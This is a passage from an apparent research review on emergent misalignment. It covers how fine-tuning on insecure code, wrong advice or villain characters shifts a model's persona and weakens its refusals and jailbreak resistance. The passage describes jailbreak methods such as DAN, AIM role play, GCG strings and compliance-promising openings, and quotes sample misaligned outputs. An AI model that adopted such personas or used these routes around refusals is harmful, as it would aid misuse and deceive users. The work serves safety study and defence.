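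How often a fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The rate also depends on the model. Drake and Eberstadt cite about 50% for GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

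Two controls helped narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become misaligned in this way, so training on code was not enough to cause it. In the other control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security course, and the misalignment largely disappeared. The code was nearly identical, but the assistant now appeared to be helping a teacher rather than sabotaging a trusting user. The apparent intent behind the answers therefore seemed to matter more than the code.

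This result may not hold for smaller models. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time. In the first update to the weights, the insecure data did push the model towards misaligned answers harder than the educational data, as expected, but the difference was only about 7% of the push shared by both datasets.

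Other evidence suggests that training data need not be harmful to make a model misaligned. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. For mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% when the training answers were mildly wrong to over 60% when they were most absurd.

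They then fine-tuned the model on false versions of 12 recent news events, using two datasets for each. One was generated by a model instructed to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false. The other described a world in which the falsehood was true. The first dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, and models that still internally represented the true fact after training were generally the most misaligned. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute this to the conflict between what a model asserts and what it represents as true. The result would also make sense if fine-tuning taught the model what kind of speaker it was, since only the first dataset suggests a speaker who is lying rather than sincerely mistaken.

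### Bad advice without lost refusals

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), from OpenAI, developed the most influential version of the persona account. It first showed that emergent misalignment was not specific to code. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and science, and used GPT-4o to write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the wrong datasets made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

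They also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it already scored 7% on their misalignment test because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. Training on bad advice made it about as broadly misaligned as it made the ordinary model. Emergent misalignment is therefore more than a loss of refusals, since this model refused few or no harmful requests before the fine-tuning.

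Fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment even when the model has no badly behaved model's answers to copy. To test whether copying another model's character explained the misalignment, Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own answers and received only a score for each. Rewarding wrong answers still caused broad misalignment. In the reasoning it wrote before answering, the model sometimes took on another identity, such as a "bad boy" persona, AntiGPT or DAN, the character from the early jailbreaks.

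### Comparing features before and after training

To build a persona vector, researchers have to choose a trait in advance. Wang and colleagues wanted to find out what had changed without deciding beforehand what to look for, so they used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation h as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

h ≈ b + Σ aᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ is a fixed direction, aᵢ is how strongly it is present in this activation, and b is a constant. Training keeps the sum close to h while keeping almost every aᵢ at zero. Because only a few directions are active at once, each tends to correspond to something people can recognise, such as a subject or a tone. Researchers call these directions features or latents.

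Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model as it processed pretraining text, and it learned 2.1 million features. They then compared the original and fine-tuned models.

1. They ran both models on 44 questions that might draw out misaligned answers, and calculated how much each feature's average activation had risen after fine-tuning.
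2. They kept the 1,000 features that had risen most, averaged over nine misaligned models.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment. They also checked that steering against these features made the misaligned models behave better.
4. They looked at the texts that activated each of the ten features most strongly, to work out what it represented.

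The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's examples include a German airman laughing about shooting at crowds in wartime, a scheming character in Harry Potter fan fiction and a man boasting about his system for seducing women. Several of the other nine features represent kinds of sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

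In chat data, the toxic persona feature was most active on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt an abnormal character, such as DAN. This is direct evidence that persona shifts and jailbreaks are connected, because a role-play prompt activates the same feature as training on bad advice. However, it does not show that a model whose toxic persona has grown stronger is easier to jailbreak. The model might instead behave badly without any attack.

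Steering towards the feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Steering away from it almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but was less effective in the one trained on bad legal advice. The feature therefore helps cause the misalignment, though it does not account for everything fine-tuning changed.

The rise in this feature also perfectly separated the misaligned fine-tuned models from the aligned ones. This was partly to be expected, because Wang and colleagues had selected features partly for how much they rose in nine of the misaligned models. Their experiments mixing good and bad examples are a more independent test. The feature rose noticeably with only 5% bad data, while the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Visible misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. A model's persona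 may therefore begin to shift before the change is visible in its answers.

Wang and colleagues explain the spread of bad behaviour by the characters that a model learns in pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice has to make such advice more probable, and an easy way to do that is to strengthen a character who would give it. The same character also recommends crimes and wants power, so these behaviours become more probable too. Marks and colleagues similarly propose that post-training selects one character from many, but in this case fine-tuning selects a harmful one.

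### The assistant persona also weakens

Training on bad advice strengthens a villain persona and also weakens the model's usual assistant persona. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a December 2025 follow-up, applied the same method to the features whose activation fell most after this training. The one that fell furthest responds to clear explanatory writing, much like ChatGPT's usual style, and is more active than any other feature at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" feature. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with less than 1% of answers incoherent.

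Suppressing the feature in the original model instead made its answers whimsical and abstract. Many of the features that best restored good behaviour caused little misalignment when researchers suppressed them. Weakening the assistant persona may therefore allow another character to replace it without determining which one. This agrees with the finding from the Assistant Axis that an angel and a demon can be about equally far from the Assistant.

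### Where the characters come from

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It compared each misaligned model with one trained on good answers about the same subject, which excluded changes caused by the subject. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role play rose in all four models, while features for refusals, empathy and assistant identity fell. But most of the 200 features that changed most had no clear connection with alignment.

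Steering again showed that some of these features affect behaviour. In Gemma 3 27B, steering the original model with a feature that activates on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. But only about 20% of the features the researchers picked as promising caused any misalignment, and features picked at random from those that had changed most almost never did. The size of a feature's increase also did not predict how much misalignment it could cause.

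To find out where the features came from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated them. They found many stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power. The models' pretraining data is secret, so the web documents are only a stand-in for it. Still, the results fit the idea that models learn such characters from ordinary human writing.

However, fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, whereas fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Training on documents about a villain may teach a model that such a character exists, while training on questions and answers may teach it to reply as that character. The wording typical of language models might also explain the difference, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

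### Removing and transplanting a persona

Nadaf tested whether the persona exists before fine-tuning and whether misalignment depends on it. Nadaf ran the same text through the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, first with a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and then with one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the text was identical, the difference in activations came from how the model represented the speaker. Across four subjects, the main directions of difference overlapped about 650 times as much as random directions would. These directions form a small subspace of the activation space, and most of that subspace was distinct from directions for writing style.

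Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the identified subspace to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the bad behaviour that the data was meant to teach, so it may have prevented the persona shift by blocking most of the relevant learning. The results also come from a single model that had already been post-trained, so they cannot show that the subspace dates from pretraining.

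Drake and Eberstadt moved a persona direction between models based on the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B. They calculated the direction as the difference between a fine-tuned model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers, then added it to a model based on the other version. About 2.8% of the recipient's answers became misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. The recipient had never had the harmful training, so it must already have represented something like the same character. The effect was small, though, and adding the direction to the instruction-tuned model without any further training barely worked.

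They also removed the persona direction of a model trained on bad medical advice, which cut its misaligned answers from about 21% to about 10%. Removing a random direction, or the persona direction from insecure code, did not have this effect.

When Drake and Eberstadt used the direction to steer the model away from the persona while training all its weights on bad medical advice, misalignment surprisingly rose from about 19% to about 28%, and from about 24% to about 50% in a 7-billion-parameter model. The training may have compensated for the steering by pushing the weights further towards the persona. Nadaf removed a whole subspace from a different model rather than steering against one direction, which may explain why the results differ. A direction that causes misalignment in a finished model is not necessarily safe to suppress during training.

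### LoRA and full fine-tuning

The training method can also affect whether a persona shifts. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same data with a rank-32 LoRA adapter and with full fine-tuning. The table shows how often the instruction-tuned version gave misaligned answers. The code results combine four training runs, and the medical results come from one.

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
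|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Secure code | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

LoRA made the model misaligned with both harmful datasets, while full fine-tuning did so only with the medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it strengthens an existing character that would write such code. Full fine-tuning would have room to learn the skill separately. Their explanation is supported by a drop in misalignment from 10.4% with a rank-1 adapter to 1.3% with a rank-64 adapter. But the larger adapters also fitted the training data better, so rank may not be the only cause.

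This pattern is probably not general. It did not appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, where misalignment stayed low at every rank, and one of the five LoRA runs at 32 billion parameters showed no effect. Full fine-tuning on insecure code can also change other models substantially. Costa and Vicente (2026) report in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that GPT-4.1 averaged 41.9 out of 100 for alignment after they trained it this way through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, compared with 93.6 after training on secure code.

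### One persona or several?

Misaligned models behave in different ways, although the phrase "toxic persona" suggests that they all acquire the same character. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on wrong advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. Models with the same overall misalignment rate often differed greatly in how much of each behaviour they showed.

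The models' activations also suggest several related personas rather than one. Drake and Eberstadt compared persona directions from models trained on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice. After correcting for how activations generally tend to point the same way, they found the highest similarity, 0.27, between code and medicine. The other five pairs scored between 0.03 and 0.12. A single shared persona would give values much closer to 1. Repeated training runs on the same code data gave similarities of 0.75 to 0.84 before this correction.

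Fine-tuning may change a model's persona while leaving its internal representation of possible personas much the same. Aneja, Mittal and colleagues found in *Intrinsic Guardrails* that the directions for the Big Five, the Dark Triad and traits such as sycophancy kept nearly the same arrangement after harmful fine-tuning, so directions calculated in the original model could control the misaligned models. Removing the directions that separate good from bad social behaviour, including the "evil" persona vector, raised misalignment above 40%, and strengthening them reduced it below 3%. The "evil" vector may both promote bad conduct and carry information that a model needs to recognise and avoid it, which would explain why strengthening these directions reduced misalignment.

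Costa and Vicente argue that fine-tuning degrades a model's whole space of personas. They had models play 100 characters and answer a questionnaire about moral values. GPT-4o chose an answer at one end of the scale 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The characters also became less consistent when asked the same question again. Across four model families, consistency fell by an average of 75% with insecure code and 60% with secure code, so most of the loss came from fine-tuning in general.

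These findings are compatible if the directions stay in place but the model distinguishes less finely between characters. Exploratory measurements on several open models suggest another possibility, that fine-tuning shifts all of a model's roles in roughly the same direction. A similar shift appeared in a fine-tuned model that stayed aligned, so the shift alone cannot explain misalignment. Models were more misaligned when the assistant role had moved further than their other roles.

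### Is it just ordinary generalisation?

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning affects a model's answers to some questions more than others, depending on how similar the questions are to the training data. They reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. To test their account, they recorded the original model's activations on 822 prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer, and measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts received more harmful answers. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

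Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. They averaged the scores of neighbouring prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer that gave the strongest correlation, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate.

Models fine-tuned on insecure code tended to give more harmful answers to questions closer to their training data, while a prompt telling models to be evil affected answers regardless of that distance. In four fine-tuned models, the average correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer was −0.75. When Li and colleagues instead told the original models to be evil, the correlation was only −0.08, even though the answers were more harmful on average.

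The format of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, the code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average. Misalignment directions also failed to transfer between some models. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%.

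These results are strong evidence against a single evil character that takes over every conversation. They are weaker evidence against personas in general, because a model might adopt a bad character mainly when a question resembles those it answered badly in training, just as human character depends on the situation. The persona account offers an explanation for why training on bad car advice should lead to suggestions of bank robbery rather than just more bad advice. Similarity to the training data doesn't explain this, though it helps explain where misalignment appears.

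### Stopping before misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) argue in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that much emergent misalignment results from training for too long. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure and secure code and had them complete 240 neutral sentences, one of which began with a betrayal by someone trusted. When trained on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, but when trained on insecure code, it wrote about going after the person with a gun. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned only if it did significantly worse after training on insecure code than after training on secure code.

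Only two of the 12 models, both with over 200 billion parameters, were misaligned in both training runs. Three others were misaligned in one. Copies of the models saved during training show that, on average, they had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task before any misalignment appeared. In five of the seven misaligned runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task. For GPT-4o, where such copies were not available, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task.

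Early stopping worked much less well for bad medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, and none could retain 90% of task performance without misalignment. The test included questions about safety and harm, so training on dangerous medical advice may have directly taught the models some of the behaviour the test measured. This may also explain why Vetter and colleagues found strong effects in models far smaller than 200 billion parameters, since they trained on bad advice about medicine, law and security.

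The overtraining and persona-shift explanations may be compatible, since the first concerns when misalignment appears and the second concerns what changes inside the model. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature rise in models that still passed their misalignment test, so an early-stopped model might already have begun to shift. Schreiber and Goldstein found some sign of this when they used adversarial prompts. Their early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version, although their early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as badly as the version trained on secure code.

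### How easily the change reverses

Wang and colleagues also found that a little good data could undo the change. They fine-tuned the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code again, using about 120 examples of secure code, and misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. A similar amount of training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5%. This is what one might expect if a persona shift caused the misalignment, since the good examples would only need to restore the assistant persona, not correct each bad behaviour separately. The model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code, so its general character had recovered more fully than its behaviour on the original task.

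Later work casts doubt on how complete such recoveries are. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that near-instant recovery depended largely on differences in the length of the training answers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that further training on helpful, honest and harmless conversations can leave a model that passes standard tests but becomes broadly misaligned again when a prompt contains certain cues. An ordinary persona test could therefore show that the assistant had returned even though some prompts could still bring out the other character.

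## What happens to jailbreak resistance when a model is trained into a new character?

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that training a model on a new identity could weaken its refusals, two years before researchers described emergent misalignment. They wrote only ten training conversations, in which the model had a new name and a completely obedient character. In some conversations the model described this identity, and in others it gave a fixed opening that promised compliance and then carried out a harmless request, such as writing something funny about cats. None contained anything toxic, and neither OpenAI's moderation system nor a GPT-4 judge flagged them.

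The researchers then gave the models 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of prohibited use. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5. This rate rose from 0% to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0% to 72.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose gradually, reaching 7.3% after three passes through the ten conversations and 49.1% after five.

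Every test instruction came with a prompt describing the obedient identity, both before and after training. The original models never complied with these instructions, so the prompt alone cannot explain the result. Because the prompt is itself a role-play attack, the rates are attack success rates. But Qi and colleagues do not report how often these models answered the same instructions without the prompt, so some of the increase could be compliance that did not depend on it.

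The new identity may not have been the main cause either. The training also taught the models to begin answers by promising to comply, and Wei and colleagues had already argued that a refusal is unlikely after such an opening. Training a model on the same opening without the new identity would have helped separate the two effects. When Qi and colleagues added ten examples of safe behaviour to the training data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 87.3% to 13.0%. They measured only harmful answers, so the model might have kept its obedient identity even though it refused more often.

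### Evil, sycophantic and hallucinating models

Su and colleagues tested the connection between character and jailbreaks more directly. They took Wang and colleagues' questions about health, careers and car maintenance and had GPT-5 answer 6,000 on each subject as an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating assistant (one that confidently states invented facts). They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on these answers. The questions were ordinary and the same for every character, so the datasets differed mainly in how the assistant replied.

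One user asks about ankle discomfort after cold showers. The evil assistant advises ignoring it and says it hopes the problem becomes chronic. The sycophantic assistant praises the user's insight at length, then recommends seeing a doctor. The hallucinating assistant diagnoses an invented condition and suggests wearing enchanted copper anklets.

For the jailbreak test, Su and colleagues combined 100 malicious instructions with prompts written for each character to encourage the trait the model had learned. The prompts did not use the usual role-play wording or tell the model to ignore its safety rules. A judge model counted an answer as a success only if it contained substantive harmful help. The table shows the attack success rates.

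| | Evil | Sycophantic | Hallucinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the character | 76% | 56% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, trained on the character | 81% | 45% | 81% |

The original models almost never gave harmful help in response to the same prompts, so training made these attacks work. Su and colleagues argue that the prompts activated a character the models had acquired in training. In the evil version of Qwen, activations were far along the evil persona vector during answers to successful jailbreaks, but stayed near the baseline when the model refused a plain harmful request. In a related experiment, models trained to show a character only in response to a cue usually refused harmful requests without the cue but often gave harmful help with it.

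### Did the character cause the change?

Su and colleagues do not report how often the models trained on a character answered plain harmful requests, so it is hard to judge how much more susceptible to jailbreaks the models became. If the evil version of Llama answered 5% of plain requests, the attack overturned about 75% of its refusals (71 of 95). If it answered 60%, the attack overturned only 40% of its refusals (16 of 40), and much of the apparent vulnerability came from requests the model would answer without an attack. Some plain requests failed in the activation analysis, so the model did not answer all of them, but the analysis does not show how often it did.

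The activation analysis is also weak evidence about why the jailbreaks worked. It compares successful attacks with failed plain requests, so it mostly compares harmful answers with refusals. Whatever the cause, a malicious answer would probably lie further along an evil persona vector than a polite refusal.

Their jailbreak results also lack a useful control. Elsewhere in the study, they fine-tuned the same models on incorrect advice that did not express a particular character, and these models scored close to zero for both misalignment and the evil trait. Testing them on the same jailbreak prompts would have helped show whether character mattered. If these models had also complied with most harmful requests, the likely cause would have been fine-tuning on poor answers, or fine-tuning in general. If they had resisted, the case for character would have been much stronger.

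Each model received only the prompt that matched its character, so the results also cannot show whether the match mattered. Su and colleagues could have tested this by giving all three prompts to all three kinds of model. If only the evil prompt worked on the evil model, this would suggest that the prompt activated the model's learned character. If all three worked equally well, the training had probably weakened the model's resistance more generally. Their sample prompts for the sycophantic and hallucinating models also penalise disagreement or doubt. Such instructions pressure a model to comply, as many older jailbreaks did, and could work without activating a character.

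Malice also does not easily explain the differences between the characters. The hallucinating version of Qwen was as vulnerable as the evil one, although its training data expressed no wish to hurt anyone. The sycophantic models had the lowest attack success rates, even though sycophancy seems the trait most likely to make a model give in to a user. The evil models expressed their trait less strongly in ordinary answers than the other two did, as measured by TES, but they had the highest attack success rate on Llama and tied for the highest on Qwen.

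All three characters may care less about the consequences of their answers than the default assistant does. If so, a model could lose some resistance without becoming malicious. The training might also have damaged refusals regardless of character. The judge checked whether an answer contained harmful content but not whether its instructions would work, so some of the hallucinating models' successful answers may have been made-up instructions that only sounded dangerous.

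### Villains refuse less than heroes

Comparing many characters trained in the same way better tests whether the particular character matters. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to play each of 95 characters. The characters came from RoleBench, a role-playing dataset that includes real people and figures from films and novels. The models' average refusal rate on the harmful requests in AdvBench fell from 98.46% to 74.78%.

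These requests contained no jailbreak, so the result shows greater compliance with direct requests rather than greater susceptibility to jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues looked more closely at ten characters, randomly choosing four with mostly positive personalities, four with mostly negative ones and two who were hard to classify. The model trained to play Queen Catherine refused 94.0% of harmful requests, and the one trained to play Stephen Hawking refused 88.9%. The refusal rate was 44.7% for Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, and 23.5% for Freddy Krueger, the murderer in the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films.

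These models all went through the same kind of training, so fine-tuning in general cannot explain the gap of about 70 points between Queen Catherine and Freddy Krueger. The pattern resembles the contrast between Anthropic's prompted angel and demon. This is better evidence that the choice of character affects refusals than Su and colleagues' results are.

But the characters' training data also differed in content. Zhao and colleagues found that the Gaston lines that seemed likely to weaken safety were more abrasive and exaggerated than his other lines. The model trained as Freddy Krueger might therefore have refused less often because it learned a villain's character or because it practised writing hostile replies. These causes are hard to separate because the model learns the character from the character's lines.

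The villains also gave less harmful help than the refusal rate suggests. GPT-4o judged only whether an answer explicitly rejected the request, so a useless or irrelevant answer counted as a failure to refuse. When a user asked what would happen if they gave their mother bleach, the fine-tuned Gaston laughed at the idea and boasted that no one drinks like Gaston. The reply is disturbing but contains no harmful instructions, so it would not count as a successful jailbreak under Su and colleagues' stricter standard.

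### Plain requests and jailbreaks give different results

Zhao and colleagues also tested five jailbreaks on versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B trained on the ten characters. After full fine-tuning, all three models refused fewer plain harmful requests, but only Llama became less resistant to jailbreaks. Its average refusal rate under jailbreaks fell from 78.8% to 46.1%, while Qwen's rose from 45.6% to 47.3% and Gemma's rose from 30.4% to 35.9%.

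Part of the reason may be that two of the jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher or in computer code. A model has to decode the request before answering, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that learning to play a character made the models worse at decoding. Gemma's refusal rate under the cipher attack rose from 25% to 77.5%, but a model like this may seem safer only because it has become less capable.

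Two other attacks do not depend on decoding. AIM prompts the model to play an amoral, Machiavellian adviser, and GCG adds a nearly nonsensical string found by automated search. The table shows average refusal rates across the ten characters, before and after full fine-tuning.

| | Plain AdvBench requests | AIM role play | GCG strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 98.5% → 76.4% | 100% → 53.2% | 90% → 56.6% |
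| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.0% → 88.2% | 92% → 68.2% | 88% → 75.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.4% → 93.1% | 6% → 7.5% | 90% → 71.8% |

Dividing the refusal rate under attack by the plain refusal rate gives a rough estimate of the share of refusals that survive the attack, and the remainder is the share overturned. For Llama, AIM overturned no refusals before fine-tuning and about 30% afterwards. For Qwen, the share rose from about 7% to 23%. Gemma's resistance to AIM was already so low before fine-tuning that it could not fall much further. Under GCG, the share overturned rose from about 9% to 26% for Llama, 11% to 14% for Qwen and 9% to 23% for Gemma.

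By this estimate, fine-tuning usually made the models easier to jailbreak as well as more compliant with plain requests. On Llama and Qwen, the role-play attack's effectiveness increased more than that of the nonsense strings, as would be expected if a change of character mainly weakens resistance to prompts that work through character. But the strings also became more effective on all three models, so the characters had probably lost some general resistance too.

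The training method also mattered. When Zhao and colleagues used LoRA adapters instead of full fine-tuning, Llama refused 92.6% of AIM requests and 87.8% of plain ones. AIM therefore didn't help the attacker on average, although these models had also learned to play the ten characters. The estimates are imprecise because the attacks used only 100 or 50 of the 520 AdvBench requests. The study also didn't include a comparison with models trained on a similar amount of ordinary conversation, so it is unclear how much of the extra susceptibility came from the characters.

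### Teaching a role while keeping refusals

Zhao and colleagues developed a training method, SaRFT, to teach a character without losing as many refusals. It starts by finding the training replies that are most likely to weaken safety for that character. For a prompt x and reply y, it calculates two scores:

s_role = log[π_role(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

s_unsafe = log[π_unsafe(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

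Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability the original model gives the reply. π_role is the same model's probability when a system prompt describes the character, and π_unsafe is its probability when that prompt also tells it to ignore moral and legal limits. SaRFT flags the reply as potentially harmful if s_unsafe is larger than s_role.

Suppose the character prompt makes a reply twice as likely as in the original model, and the unsafe prompt makes it four times as likely. The scores are log 2 (about 0.69) and log 4 (about 1.39), so SaRFT flags the reply. The method flagged about 40% of Freddy Krueger's examples and 41% of Gaston's, compared with 27% of Queen Catherine's and 20% of Stephen Hawking's.

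SaRFT still trains the model on all the replies, but adds a penalty when its predictions on the flagged examples move away from those of the original model:

L = L_CE + λL_KL

L_CE is the usual fine-tuning loss, L_KL measures how far the predictions have moved on the flagged examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can learn the character freely from most of the data, but has to stay closer to its original behaviour on examples that seem to make its answers less safe.

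On Llama, ordinary full fine-tuning reduced average refusals of plain requests across three benchmarks from 95.1% to 73.0%. SaRFT kept them at 87.1% and raised refusals under the five jailbreaks from 46.1% to 62.5%. The model's role-play score was slightly higher with SaRFT than with ordinary fine-tuning (26.9 compared with 26.6). This score measures how many words and phrases the model's answers share with reference answers for the character, so it shows that the model learned to write like the character, but not that its values or other traits changed.

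Choosing the right examples mattered much more for jailbreaks than for plain requests. When Zhao and colleagues applied the penalty to a random selection of the same size, the refusal rate for plain requests recovered to 82.9%, a gain about 70% as large as SaRFT's. But the refusal rate under attack stayed below 50%. The model remained almost as easy to jailbreak as before, which a test using only plain requests would have missed.

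Restoring refusals can also weaken the character. Zhao and colleagues tried ROSE, which steers an already trained model's word choices away from what it would write under an unsafe prompt. It raised the average refusal rate for plain requests to 94.5%, almost the original level, but removed more than half of the gain in role-play score. SaRFT preserved the role much better but recovered fewer refusals. Refusal and role-play therefore conflicted to some degree, but much less when training took both into account.

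### Drunk text and spelling mistakes

A character can also come from real life. *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities* (Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere, 2026) tests whether language models become less safe when they write like drunk people. The researchers collected about 57,000 training messages from Reddit and Texts From Last Night, a website where people share messages they sent while drinking. They then induced drunk language in three ways: prompting, fine-tuning on the messages, and reinforcement learning that rewarded text resembling them.

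On JailbreakBench's harmful requests, Llama-2-7B had an attack success rate of 31% with a prompt telling it to act drunk, 51% after fine-tuning on tens of thousands of drunk messages, and 41% after reinforcement learning. The prompt was more effective than fine-tuning on two other models, with success rates of 76% compared with 63% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 90% compared with 74% for Mistral 7B.

The effect of the training is hard to measure because Shetty and colleagues' jailbreak tables do not show how often the original models answered plain harmful requests. Llama-2-7B probably answered few, since established attacks using role play and nonsense strings succeeded only 0% and 3% of the time. The same assumption is less safe for Mistral 7B. If it already answered many harmful requests, its 74% rate after fine-tuning might be only a modest increase.

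Shetty and colleagues also added an instruction to each request when they tested the fine-tuned models. Their results combine the effects of training and prompting, so they do not show whether the fine-tuned models would have answered without the instruction. They could have separated these effects by testing the original and fine-tuned models both with and without the instruction.

Some of the training messages were offensive, which might have taught the models to produce harmful text directly. A toxicity detector flagged about 11,000 of them, so Shetty and colleagues removed these and trained the models again. They also trained models on everyday dialogue with added spelling mistakes, to test whether messy writing alone could have the same effect. The table shows the attack success rates after fine-tuning.

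| | All drunk messages | Toxic messages removed | Everyday dialogue with typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51% | 58% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 60% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 81% | 85% |

Removing toxic messages made little difference, and the success rate rose on two of the three models, so toxicity is unlikely to explain the result. The dialogue with typos is a more serious problem for the idea that a drunk character made the models vulnerable. Its success rate was nearly four-fifths that of drunk text on the two Llama models, and higher than that of drunk text on Mistral.

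The results from prompting were similarly mixed. GPT-3.5 answered 45% of harmful requests when told to be drunk, 35% when told to be sober but uninhibited, and 26% when told only to make spelling mistakes. This order fits the idea that a drunk character has an effect of its own. But on Llama-2-7B, the spelling-mistake prompt succeeded 44% of the time, the drunk prompt 31%, and the uninhibited prompt 17%.

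Shetty and colleagues conclude that drunk language works through a combination of messy writing and uninhibited behaviour, but their results support a smaller role for character, at least in the open models. The fine-tuning itself, the casual style and the spelling mistakes could each have weakened refusals, so everyday dialogue without typos would have been a useful further control.

The scoring was also more generous to attackers than in Su and colleagues' experiment. The judge counted an attack as successful if the answer showed willingness to help and gave some seemingly related information. One of Shetty and colleagues' examples of a harmful answer is a fine-tuned model's reply to a request for a xenophobic speech, but the speech warns against "the twin cancers of xenophobia and nationalistic fascism". Some of the reported successes may therefore reflect confused writing rather than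 useful help with a harmful request.

### A warmer model can keep its refusals

Training for warmth gives a very different result. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations with people to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on these replies. Human raters judged the fine-tuned models to be warmer than the originals.

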